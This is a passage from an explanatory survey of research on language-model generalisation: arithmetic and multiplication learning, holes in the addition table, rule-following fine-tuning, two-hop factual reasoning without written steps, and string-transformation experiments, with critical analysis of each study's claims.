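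Researchers proposed that the model matches fragments of graphs it has seen in training. To test this, they took each number in the model's working, together with all the steps that led to it, and counted how often that fragment occurred in the training data. Fragments from correctly answered questions occurred much more often than fragments of the same depth from wrongly answered ones.

This correlation could appear even if the model did not work by matching. The fragments came from the model's own working, which may contain mistakes. A false step such as 7 × 9 = 54 will not match anything in the training data, which contains only correct arithmetic, so wrong answers would tend to have fewer matches regardless. Common fragments may also be easier. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could establish only a correlation, since they had no access to GPT-3's internal activity.

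Dziri and colleagues also sorted the errors in the models' working. A local error is a wrong step from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct step from wrong inputs. Propagation errors were usually more common, which they took as a sign that models can do single steps but can't combine them. However, one local error can cause many propagation errors. If a model multiplying 49 by 7 writes 7 × 9 = 54, it will write down 4 instead of 3, carry 5 instead of 6, get 33 instead of 34, and answer 334 instead of 343. That counts as one local error and four propagation errors, even though the model combined its steps correctly.

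The training data for written steps included no products of a four-digit and a two-digit number. When the model was tested on these products, 82.3 per cent of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. The written steps therefore can't have been the whole source of those answers. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of these products during pretraining.

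### How small errors add up

Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that long calculations are likely to fail. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a calculation needs $n$ independent steps, the chance that every step is right is $p^n$. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a calculation of 50 steps succeeds about 61 per cent of the time:

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

With 200 steps, the figure drops to 13 per cent.

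The argument assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent, and that a calculation hardly ever recovers from a mistake. The last assumption matters a great deal. For a function applied over and over, let $\epsilon$ be the chance of going wrong at a step and $c$ the chance of getting back to the correct value after an error. The probability $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps is then

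$$s_n = (1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

and it settles at $c/(c+\epsilon)$. Dziri and colleagues take $c$ to be tiny, because they consider only recovery by luck. But suppose a model checks its work and repairs 9 per cent of outstanding errors at each step. With $\epsilon$ still at 1 per cent, its accuracy levels off at 90 per cent and stays there however long the calculation runs.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, by the same formula, small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps a model completes without a mistake. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent extends that to 693 steps.

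Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions on a task in which the model doesn't have to choose a rule. The prompt gives a number for each word in a list. Each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors they added, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. So errors are not independent, and the simple formula overestimates how well these models do on long tasks.

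Models trained with RL to reason at length before answering did not become less accurate when their earlier answers were wrong. When Sinha and colleagues gave all the words at once, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432. If GPT-5 made errors independently at a constant rate and never corrected them, that accuracy would imply about one error per 10,000 steps. The additions can be done in any order, so these results may overstate how well the models would handle a chain in which each step depends on the last. They still show that a model can fail at a long calculation even when it has the right rule, so a drop in accuracy on larger products doesn't by itself show that GPT-3 had learned the wrong rule.

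### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Dziri and colleagues suggested that producing text one token at a time may be a basic obstacle to this kind of reasoning in transformers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) found a different obstacle. They trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers and gave them an ID test, with new questions of the same size. With ordinary training on questions and answers, the models got under 1 per cent of the answers completely right. Accuracy on the training questions was just as low, so the models had failed to learn the task.

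About 81 per cent of the individual digits were right, however. The models soon learned the last two digits of the product and the first, but never learned most of the middle ones. Dziri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, because the outer digits are open to shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit can often be guessed from their first digits. The middle digits require much more work. If $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units digits, $a_1$ and $b_1$ the tens digits, and so on, each position $k$ of the product needs the sum

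$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

plus whatever is carried from the position before. The units position needs only $a_0b_0$. The thousands position needs four products of its own, plus a carry that depends on six more.

Bai and colleagues found two ways to get a network of the same small size to learn all of this. The first was to include written steps at the start of training and remove eight tokens of them at each stage, until only the question and answer remained. That model got every test question right. The second was to add a term to the loss that rewards the network for tracking the running sum at each position, which gave 99 per cent accuracy. The network was therefore large enough to multiply, but ordinary training did not find a solution. Making the network larger, up to 12 layers, did not help. Bai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters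 reached 95 per cent, which suggests that much greater scale does help.

Handling numbers longer than those in training remains a separate problem. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues designed written steps specifically for multiplication, and their transformers could handle numbers two to three times as long as the training numbers.

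Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, went much further with a different kind of network, which has 321 parameters and repeatedly updates each cell of a grid using only the neighbouring cells. After training on binary numbers of two to six bits, it multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 bits. Small transformers given the same grid also learned a single update perfectly, but their accuracy on larger grids fell to zero when they had to repeat it. Wei argues that multiplication seems to require links between distant digits only because of how researchers usually lay out the numbers and which networks they use.

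Wei's network started with a grid that already contained the product of every pair of bits, and training supplied the correct next state for each step, so the network only had to learn how to move and carry numbers. Still, the rule it learned from small examples worked on enormous ones. Together with the results of Bai and colleagues, this suggests that GPT-3's failure in 2023 came from how it was trained and how the task was set out, not from a fixed limit on what neural networks can learn about multiplication.

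### A square missing from the addition table

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (February 2024), Hu, Tang and colleagues removed training examples similar to the test questions to see what role they played. They distinguish case-based reasoning, which depends on training examples close to the question, from rule-based reasoning, which works wherever the rule applies.

The 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 can be laid out in a square table, with one number along each side. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a random 70 per cent of the table, and it got all the remaining sums right. They then trained it on everything except a block of 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. This time it got sums near the edge of the missing block right but failed on those in the middle.

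The amount of training data can't explain the hole, because the second training set was larger than the first. The model had also trained on every number. For instance, it had seen 50 added to 10 and to 90, but never to anything between 40 and 60. The test is out of distribution only in that the combinations are new. When Hu and colleagues balanced the training data so that every number appeared equally often, the hole remained. It also appeared when they moved the block, used a table 25 times as large, or switched to other tasks such as addition in base 9. The hole vanished when the block was only 10 wide, presumably because every sum in the block was close to a training example.

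This is more direct evidence than the fragment counts in *Faith and Fate*. The same sums were hard only when their neighbours were missing from the training data, so the difficulty of the sums themselves can't explain the failure. Addition is the right rule for every question in the table, so this isn't rule overfitting in the strict sense. The model learned something less general than addition but more than a list of memorised answers, because it could answer new sums near the edge.

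Hu and colleagues then trained the models to write out the working digit by digit. This greatly improved accuracy on the larger blocks, but the models still failed on sums that needed a step missing from training. In 47 + 48, for example, the working first adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, and then adds 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens place. The model fails at this last step because it never appeared in training. All pairs of numbers between 40 and 49 were left out, so no training sum had 4 + 4 in the tens place. The step can't occur in the units place either, because nothing is ever carried into it. The model gets 42 + 43 right because that sum needs only 4 + 4, which occurs in the units place of many training sums, such as 14 + 24. It fails on 57 + 58 because no training sum had 5 + 5 in the tens place.

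Hu and colleagues conclude that models that write out their steps still rely on familiar cases. But this could count as rule-based reasoning under their own definition. They accept that even a person adding by rule has to remember some basic steps, and they count reasoning as rule-based if it needs a finite set of such steps that a reasonable training set could cover. Column addition needs only 200, one for each ordered pair of digits with and without a carry. The model had learned to work from right to left and carry, and it did so on new sums. But it treated each basic step as a separate fact, so knowing 4 + 4 = 8 did not help it find 4 + 4 + 1.

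### Pretrained models and unfamiliar digits

GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and the results for larger models are less clear-cut. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B from scratch on addition in base 9. It got 30.2 per cent of the sums in the missing block right, compared with 92 per cent of test sums after training on a random split. When they fine-tuned the pretrained version, accuracy did not clearly drop in the missing block.

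Pretraining might have taught the model a general rule for addition, or only patterns that happen to suit numbers written in ordinary digits. To test which, Hu and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. If the model can learn a rule for base-9 addition from examples, the rule should work equally well in either notation. The pretrained model learned the lettered training sums almost perfectly, but its accuracy again dropped on the sums left out of training. This suggests that its earlier success depended partly on the familiar digits, though letters may also be harder for the model to process for reasons unrelated to rules.

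GPT-3.5 did far better. Hu and colleagues removed a block that made up 18.5 per cent of a much larger base-9 table, and the model still got 97.5 per cent of the missing sums right, compared with 99.98 per cent with a random split. Its errors clustered in one area of the block, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of case-based reasoning. The clustering shows that nearby examples made some difference, but a model that gets so many sums right in such a large gap has clearly learned something very close to the general rule.

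### Quoting the rule line by line

Hu and colleagues suspected that written steps fail because they show what to do but not why, so they proposed rule-following fine-tuning (RFFT), which puts the rule itself in the prompt as a short program for adding two numbers. The program takes the last digit of each number, adds them and any carry, writes down the last digit of the total, and repeats until no digits are left. The model learns to copy each line before executing it, and to state the values before and after.

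For 59 + 13, the model copies the line `total=digit1+digit2+carry` and then substitutes the values to get 9 + 3 + 0 = 12. Ordinary written steps would contain only "9+3+0=2", and the model would have to learn from many examples that the 0 is the carry.

The models were trained on numbers of one to five digits and tested on longer ones. Llama-2-7B got 91.1 per cent of nine-digit sums right with RFFT, compared with under 40 per cent with ordinary written steps. After RFFT on just 100 examples, GPT-3.5 got over 95 per cent of 12-digit sums right. GPT-3.5 could already add well, so the examples probably taught it a way of working more than addition itself.

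The models always chose the right line of the program, and the remaining mistakes came from carrying it out wrongly, for example by deleting two digits from the end of a list instead of one. These mistakes became more frequent as the numbers got longer. Llama-2-7B was 99.6 per cent accurate on six-digit sums but only 91.1 per cent accurate on nine-digit sums. With a constant error rate per digit, it would have been about 99.4 per cent accurate on the nine-digit sums. The error rate was therefore not constant, as in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

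It is less clear which part of RFFT improves accuracy. RFFT answers are far longer than ordinary written steps. Hu and colleagues allowed Llama-2-7B up to 4,096 tokens for RFFT and 512 for the ordinary steps. They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Accuracy barely changed when they took the program out of the prompt, but it fell sharply when they stopped the model from quoting the program line by line in its answer.

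Every training example used the same program, so the model could learn to recite it from the answers without reading the rule. In this experiment, RFFT worked as a very detailed form of written steps, and the test didn't show that the model could follow a rule supplied by someone else. Hu and colleagues tested RFFT only on longer numbers and some other tasks, and did not check whether it helps when a block of the addition table is left out of training.

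### From one program to 88 tasks

A fairer test of rule-following would use a different rule for each task. In *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) collected 88 tasks that involve repeating an operation, such as moving all the zeros in a list to the end, tracking a coin through a series of flips, or adding two numbers. Most came from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Their method, Meta-RFFT, first trains a model on 76 of the tasks, each with its own program in the prompt. It then briefly fine-tunes the model on one of the other 12, using inputs of length 1 to 5. They then test the model on inputs of length up to 30.

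As inputs got longer, a 7-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 model lost accuracy more slowly after Meta-RFFT than after RFFT on the target task alone. A 32-billion-parameter version lost hardly any, even at length 30. *Beyond Single-Task*, a revised version of the paper with 86 tasks, reports that the larger model got 95 per cent of 30-digit sums right after fine-tuning on sums of up to five digits. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B got 72 and 32 per cent right, respectively. Neither was fine-tuned on the task and both had to choose their own method, so the comparison favours Meta-RFFT.

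Much of Meta-RFFT's benefit came from better counting of repeated steps. Models trained on a single task often stopped repeating the operation too early or didn't stop at all, and Meta-RFFT made these errors less common. This skill carries over between tasks, but it is narrower than following rules in general. The first stage of Meta-RFFT training also included inputs of up to length 15, which the single-task models never saw. A test at length 30 is therefore six times as long as anything the Meta-RFFT model saw in the target task, but only twice as long as what it had practised on other tasks. Researchers could measure how much the longer inputs helped by limiting the first stage to length 5 as well.

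Two further experiments are better evidence that the models follow the rule they are given. In one, Hu, Kang and colleagues added 100,000 artificial tasks to the first stage, each with its own randomly assembled program, so the model could not succeed by reciting a memorised program. It then did much better than the original Qwen model on unfamiliar tasks, with no further fine-tuning and only one worked example in the prompt. In the other, they replaced the program for one task with numbered instructions in plain English. Meta-RFFT still did better than single-task RFFT on long inputs, although neither the wording nor the commands matched the first stage. They tested this on only one task, which is a small sample.

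### Following a rule and finding one

In the experiments on the addition table, the models had only examples, and many of them learned something less general than addition. RFFT avoids this problem because a person who already knows the rule writes it down. This is useful in practice, since people have written down many rules, but it doesn't make the model better at discovering a rule from data.

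Examples in the prompt don't seem to solve the problem either, at least for older models. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 base-9 sums that it rarely got right without examples, along with ten worked examples. Five were chosen at random and five differed from the question by only one digit. In all 14 sums they studied, the similar examples contributed more to the model's success than the random ones. If the model had worked out the rule from the examples, both kinds should have been about equally useful.

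Choosing between known rules is a third skill, and a model that invents Ana's birthplace fails at it. Neither RFFT nor Meta-RFFT tests this skill, because each prompt contains the one program that fits the question. But the programs do include conditions. The addition program takes the next digit of a number if there is one and otherwise uses 0, and the model has to write out which case applies before it continues. A rule for citizenship could have the same form, with the school as the fallback if the birthplace is unknown. The model would then have to write out whether it knows the birthplace, but it could get that wrong and still follow the rule correctly.

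## Two-step factual questions answered without written steps

Suppose a model knows that Bruno was born in Lyon and that Lyon is in France. If asked which country Bruno was born in, it can write out both facts and then the answer, as the models trained on KnowReason did with their invented entities. If it has to answer immediately, it must find Lyon and look up its country internally. Researchers call Lyon the bridge entity because it links the two facts.

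Two-step factual questions all need the same rule, which is to look up one fact and use the result to look up a second. A model therefore doesn't have to choose between rules, but it can still fail to apply this one to facts it has never combined before. This is a different error from inventing Ana's birthplace, though both produce a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

### Facts that training never combines

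Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 random facts linking it to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. The rule for combining two of them is

$$(h, r_1, b) \wedge (b, r_2, t) \Rightarrow (h, r_1, r_2, t)$$

In Bruno's case, $h$ is Bruno, $r_1$ is the relation "birthplace", $b$ is Lyon, $r_2$ is "country" and $t$ is France. The network receives $h$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ and has to predict $t$.

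Wang and colleagues trained the network on all 40,000 single facts but left 2,000 of them out of the two-hop training examples. They combined the other 38,000 into about 274,000 two-hop examples, or 7.2 per fact. The in-distribution (ID) test used new combinations of those 38,000 facts. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the network had to combine two of the remaining 2,000 facts, both of which it could recall separately.

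After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99 per cent of the training examples right, but its in-distribution accuracy had not risen above 9.2 per cent. That accuracy kept rising and became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Such late generalisation is called grokking. Dziri and colleagues had looked for it in GPT-3 without success. Out-of-distribution accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

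Grokking came sooner with more two-hop examples per fact, while the total amount of data made little difference. With 18 examples per fact, ID accuracy reached 96.7 per cent before the network had finished fitting the training data. Each first fact can be followed by only about 19 second facts that aren't withheld, so the training data already contained about 95 per cent of the possible combinations, which makes the high accuracy less impressive. Larger networks learned in fewer steps but still failed on the withheld facts.

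### Where the network keeps each fact

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, eight in this case. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Wang and colleagues examined these states with the "logit lens" and causal tracing. The logit lens converts a hidden state into the token it most resembles, as if the network had to answer at that point. For causal tracing, the researchers ran the network on a question, ran it again with one token changed so that the answer changed, and copied a single hidden state from the second run into the first. If this often changed the first answer, the state was part of the computation.

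After grokking, the network would answer the question about Bruno as follows:

1. The lower layers look up Bruno's birthplace. By layer 5, the hidden state at the token for "birthplace" represents Lyon.
2. The hidden state at the token for "country" carries that relation up to layer 5 without using it yet.
3. The layers above combine Lyon with "country" and retrieve France.

Information only moves upward through the layers. The lower layers may have stored the fact that Lyon is in France, but the computation has already passed them by the time Lyon has been identified, so the upper layers need their own copy. Storing that copy reduces the training loss if the fact served as a second hop in some training examples, but not if it only appeared by itself, because the lower copy is then enough for every training question. On the OOD questions, Wang and colleagues could still read the correct bridge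 entity at layer 5. The network had learned the right rule and completed the first step, but its upper layers had not stored the fact needed for the second.

The same account explains the long delay before ID accuracy rises. Let $A$ be the number of single facts used in two-hop training and $\varphi$ the number of two-hop examples per fact. A network that memorises every answer has to store

$$A + \varphi A$$

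facts, while one that looks facts up in two stages stores at most $2A$. At a ratio of 7.2, that is $8.2A$ against $2A$. Memorising is quicker to learn, but continued training slowly favours the more economical solution. Weight decay, a common setting that penalises large weights, adds to this pressure, and Wang and colleagues found that more of it made grokking faster. As ID accuracy rose, the causal link between the state that represents the bridge entity and the final answer grew from very weak to strong.

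A second task in the same paper supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities 20 attributes each, such as age, and trained a network to say whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. They left 10 per cent of the facts out of all training comparisons. After grokking, the network compared these facts correctly. The two lookups don't depend on each other, so the lower layers can do both at once and the upper layers only compare the values. The network therefore needs just one copy of each fact, in the lower layers, and learning the fact by itself stores it there. So these networks can apply a learned rule to facts they never used with it in training, provided they don't need to look one up in the upper layers.

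### First hops and second hops

In the OOD questions above, both facts were withheld. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained similar networks from scratch and withheld one fact at a time. If only the upper layers lack the fact, withholding the first hop should do much less harm than withholding the second.

When Ye and colleagues withheld only the first fact, accuracy eventually rose, some time after in-distribution accuracy, but it never rose when they withheld the second. They also removed certain facts from the second position in the training examples while keeping them in the first. The network then failed on questions that needed those facts second, and its other answers were unaffected. Removing facts in this way gives stronger evidence than reading hidden states.

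The delay caused by a withheld first fact is harder to explain, since the lower layers already contain that fact. Ye and colleagues could read the correct bridge entity from the network's hidden state 81.3 per cent of the time while the network still couldn't answer such questions. The upper layers could not yet use it, because the numbers representing Lyon differed from those that represented it in the two-hop training examples. Accuracy rose as the two representations became more alike. This happened when 20 per cent of the facts were withheld, but not when 50 or 70 per cent were.

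### Reusing layers or changing the data

If the problem is that the upper layers lack a copy, one solution is to make them the same as the lower layers. Wang and colleagues built a network whose first four layers shared their weights with the last four. The input in effect went through the same four layers twice, so whatever the network stored for the first pass was also available on the second. This network learned to combine the withheld facts, though much more slowly than it learned the ID combinations. Wang and colleagues traced the original failure to the design of the transformer, in which separate layers can't share what they have stored.

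Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a similar result without changing the design. They trained GPT-2-like networks from scratch and changed only how the single facts appeared in the training data. A single fact normally appears as "Lyon, country", and the network has to predict "France". This makes "country" the second token, whereas it is the third in a two-hop question such as "Bruno, birthplace, country". Venuto and Venuto added another version of every single fact, including the withheld ones, with a meaningless placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Lyon, country". This moves "country" to third place and puts "Lyon" in second place, where the network would work out the bridge entity in a two-hop question. They added no new two-hop examples.

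On a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, out-of-distribution accuracy stayed near zero with the usual training data. With the placeholder versions, accuracy eventually reached the maximum, again long after the network had fitted its training data.

Venuto and Venuto tested what the remedy depends on in three further runs. When they gave placeholder versions to only some of the withheld facts, OOD accuracy rose only part of the way. When they removed all the two-hop examples, the network failed the ID test as well as the OOD test, so it had not learned the rule from the placeholders. When they gave placeholder versions to the withheld facts but not to the other facts, OOD accuracy did not recover.

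That last result rules out the simplest explanation, that a fact only has to appear in the right position. The placeholder version includes the name Lyon, so the lower layers could look up its country and nothing would force the upper layers to store it. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the other facts link the placeholder format to two-hop questions. The network already uses these facts as second hops, so when they also appear with a placeholder, it may come to process both formats in the same way. It could then use the withheld facts as second hops too, because they share the placeholder format. This is plausible, but the evidence is based on accuracy, not on tracing the network's computation.

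The remedy is also less certain at a larger scale. In a world the size of the original, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, out-of-distribution accuracy rose only partially within the feasible number of training steps. Adding placeholder versions of only some of the withheld facts did not improve it.

Still, the result on the small world rules out a strict architectural limit, because it shows that an ordinary transformer can learn, through ordinary training, to combine facts it has never combined in training. A weaker claim remains, which is that a network without shared layers has to learn many facts in two forms, and its training data have to favour doing so. Venuto and Venuto also cite other work from 2026 in which networks that pass through the same layers repeatedly generalised out of distribution, and handled longer chains than those in training when allowed more passes.

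### Whether a larger network helps

In *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, Wang, Panda and colleagues (2025) report that larger networks can even do worse. They trained networks of different sizes from scratch on FB15K-237, a knowledge graph with 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts, then tested them with multiple-choice questions about missing facts. For example, the training data might include that A is B's father and B is C's father, but not that A is C's grandfather. The networks answered without written steps. This was an in-distribution (ID) test because the training data included every entity and relation.

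Accuracy fell slightly once the networks passed a certain size. As they grew, loss on the test questions fell and then rose, while loss on the training data only fell. Wang, Panda and colleagues attribute this to excessive memorisation. On artificial graphs, the best size grew with the graph's complexity, by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of "graph search entropy", which is the unpredictability of a random walk through the graph multiplied by the number of entities.

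This seems to conflict with the grokking experiments, where larger networks learned faster. Training length could explain the difference. The networks trained on FB15K-237 saw each fact about 30 times, whereas the grokking run described above went through a dataset of almost the same size more than 1,000 times. The FB15K-237 networks were also trained without weight decay, which is one of the things that discourages memorising. A large network that was still memorising after 30 passes might have generalised after many more. The best network size did settle early in the runs on artificial graphs, but those runs were also short compared with grokking experiments.

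### Invented facts in pretrained models

Large pretrained models are harder to test because their training data may contain the answer to a two-hop question. Many web pages mention that the singer of "Imagine" was married to Yoko Ono, and a model can repeat this without first identifying the singer as John Lennon. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, report that such recall accounts for much but not all of the success in earlier tests. To exclude it, a test needs either invented facts or combinations of real facts that nobody is likely to have written about.

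Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 invented chains, each consisting of a person, their spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question of where the person's spouse was born, answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, so two-hop questions about them were out of distribution. The models could recall these facts and combine them when they wrote out the steps, but all four did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

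Balesni and colleagues then tried to store the facts in layers that matched the order in which the model needed them. They trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, freezing the rest of the network each time. This didn't help. If facts normally ended up in random layers and their order were the only problem, about half of the answers should have been right even without choosing the layers. Adding a loss term that encouraged the model to represent the spouse internally didn't help either.

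These results suggest that storing a fact high enough in the network is not sufficient, contrary to a simple reading of the account above. They fit better with Ye and colleagues' finding that form also matters. A model that has learned to give Hay's birthplace when the question names Hay may not be able to use the same fact when Hay is represented only by a hidden state.

The training data also did little to favour the general method over memorisation. Each chain had its own people, so the 900 single facts in the 450 complete chains came with only 450 two-hop answers. Memorising those answers means storing 450 extra facts, and so does working in two stages, which needs a second copy of each birthplace. By the storage argument, the two-stage method would have saved nothing, whereas it saved at least three quarters in the main grokking run. This comparison is rough, since a pretrained model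 starts with many mechanisms that a new network lacks. But it suggests that data in which each fact belongs to many chains might have produced a better result.

The models could combine two new facts that appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or a new fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model fine-tuned on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Ordinary text mentions Python and its creator in many ways, probably often as the second part of a longer thought, so the model may already have had that fact in a form it could use as a second hop. Balesni and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

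Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on unlikely combinations of real facts, without fine-tuning. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The questions have so many possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score under 5 per cent. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent. Gemini also got 34 per cent of the three-hop questions right, but no model did clearly better than chance with four hops.

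Opus 4 and Gemini were scored using a prompt that counted from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives a model more room to compute without letting it write any steps. Without the counting, Gemini's two-hop score was 46 per cent. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt marked any response that returned written reasoning as wrong and acknowledges a small chance that some went undetected. With better-known facts, the score for Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 per cent, which suggests that many of its errors came from poor recall rather than from combining the facts. Because the pretraining data are private, outsiders can't tell which facts had already served as second hops, so the test is not clearly in-distribution or out-of-distribution. It does show that the total failure on newly trained facts is a poor predictor of how well large models can combine facts learned in pretraining.

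### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Putting the facts in the prompt avoids the storage problem, because the model can read them each time it uses them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared this with fine-tuning on the same material. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash and replaced the words in a real hierarchy of animals and objects with nonsense. A training document might contain the facts that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony. They tested whether the model gave a higher probability to "gruds are rony" than to false alternatives, so the model could not write out steps.

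The model usually did better with the documents in the prompt, especially on such inferences and on reversed statements. The difference was extreme for invented celebrities whose names always came before their descriptions in training. When asked to pick the name that matched a description, the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, while the same model with all the facts in its prompt was almost always right. The fine-tuned model kept choosing names that had come last in other training examples, whatever the description. This is closer to rule overfitting than the two-hop failures are, because the model repeated a pattern from training where it didn't apply.

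Lampinen and colleagues put the training documents in a prompt, asked a language model to write out what followed from them, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on the expanded data did much better, in many cases better than models given the documents in the prompt. Questions about categories that training mentioned only once remained hard.

The remedy works at least partly by making the inference in advance. If the added text contains "gruds are rony", the model can recall that sentence instead of combining facts, so the test question is no longer fully OOD. This is useful when someone can foresee which inferences will matter, but writing them all out soon becomes impractical; for example, the 40,000 single facts in the grokking experiment allow about 800,000 two-hop combinations.

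Putting facts in the prompt also has limits. Lampinen and colleagues used only an eighth of the documents in their largest in-context tests, because the model did worse as the prompt got longer. Wang, Yue and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both available in 2024, on a harder comparison task with about 28,000 facts per attribute, with the relevant facts in the prompt. Neither model scored above 37.3 per cent, when guessing would score 33.3, and letting them write out their reasoning lowered their scores. A small transformer trained on the facts until it grokked scored 99.3 per cent.

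## New combinations of trained text transformations

Two-hop questions depend heavily on recall, but arithmetic and transforming short strings of letters require almost none. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used string transformations to argue that written reasoning mostly reproduces paths from training and fails when a question needs a different one.

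### Two operations on four letters

In their main experiment, the operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. A question gives four letters and two operations, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. For APPL with F1 and then F2, the working is

$$\text{APPL} \xrightarrow{F1} \text{NCCY} \xrightarrow{F2} \text{CCYN}$$

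The two operations can form four ordered pairs. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on some of the pairs and tested them on others. These are the results for questions that apply F1 twice:

| Pairs in training | Type of test | Steps and answer all correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 F1 | ID | 100.00 |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | OOD: new combination | 0.01 |
| F1 F2 | OOD: new combination, only one pair in training | 0.00 |
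| F2 F2 | OOD: new operation | 0.00 |

The last row is uninformative, because a model trained only on F2 has had no chance to learn what F1 means. The third row is not much more informative, because if every training question asks for F1 and then F2, the model can fit the data perfectly without using the operations' names.

The second row is more surprising, since the model had practised both operations in both places. Its written steps were correct on every test question, but its final answers were almost always wrong. In one question, the model had to apply F1 twice to AAAD. It correctly wrote NNNQ after the first step and named F1 as the remaining operation, but then answered NNQN, the result of applying F2 instead. The right answer is AAAD, because moving each letter 13 places twice brings it back to where it started.

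In training, whenever the first operation was F1, the second was F2, so a model that had learned "after F1, do F2" would get every training question right. It would also get a few test questions right by luck. For example, ANAN gives the same answer whether the model applies F2 or the correct second operation. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible strings, or 0.006 per cent, which rounds to the score in the table.

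A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 makes the same error, this time in its written steps as well as its answer. Given HUSP and asked to apply F1 twice, it writes UHFC, names F2 as the next operation and answers HFCU, which is consistent with those steps. Both wrong answers are the ones the trained path would give, which is a sign of overfitting.

Wrong steps can also lead to right answers. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. Applying F2 first turns APPL into PPLA, and F1 then turns that into CCYN, as before. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. When Zhao and colleagues added a third operation for which the order matters, the answers were wrong too. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point about large models in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026),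 saying that written reasoning makes them more accurate but does not necessarily match what goes on inside them.

### A few new examples and much larger models

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a share of the missing cases. A share of 0.00015 was generally enough for accuracy to recover quickly, and it recovered faster when the new cases were closer to the old ones. If the share refers to all 456,976 strings, it is about 69 examples.

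They call this a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen, and warn against mistaking it for real generalisation. But 69 examples can't supply the answers to hundreds of thousands of strings, so the model must have learned something general. In the test with three training pairs, it could already carry out F1 and F2, and probably only had to learn to act on the second name. The quick recovery suggests the model originally failed because it chose the wrong operation, although it could have chosen the right one.

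We may learn little about large pretrained models from tiny ones trained only on four-letter strings. Sean Goedecke, a blogger who is unimpressed by the paper, points out that its main model has only about 600,000 parameters. A large model is trained on a wide range of text, including many procedures in many orders, and might have learned from it that an instruction applies wherever it appears.

Later experiments by Zhao and colleagues partly answer this. Models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch, showed the same pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct. Both scored 100 per cent on trained combinations. On new combinations of trained operations, LLaMA scored 8.52 per cent and Qwen scored 0.01 per cent. Neither model answered any of the harder out-of-distribution (OOD) questions correctly.

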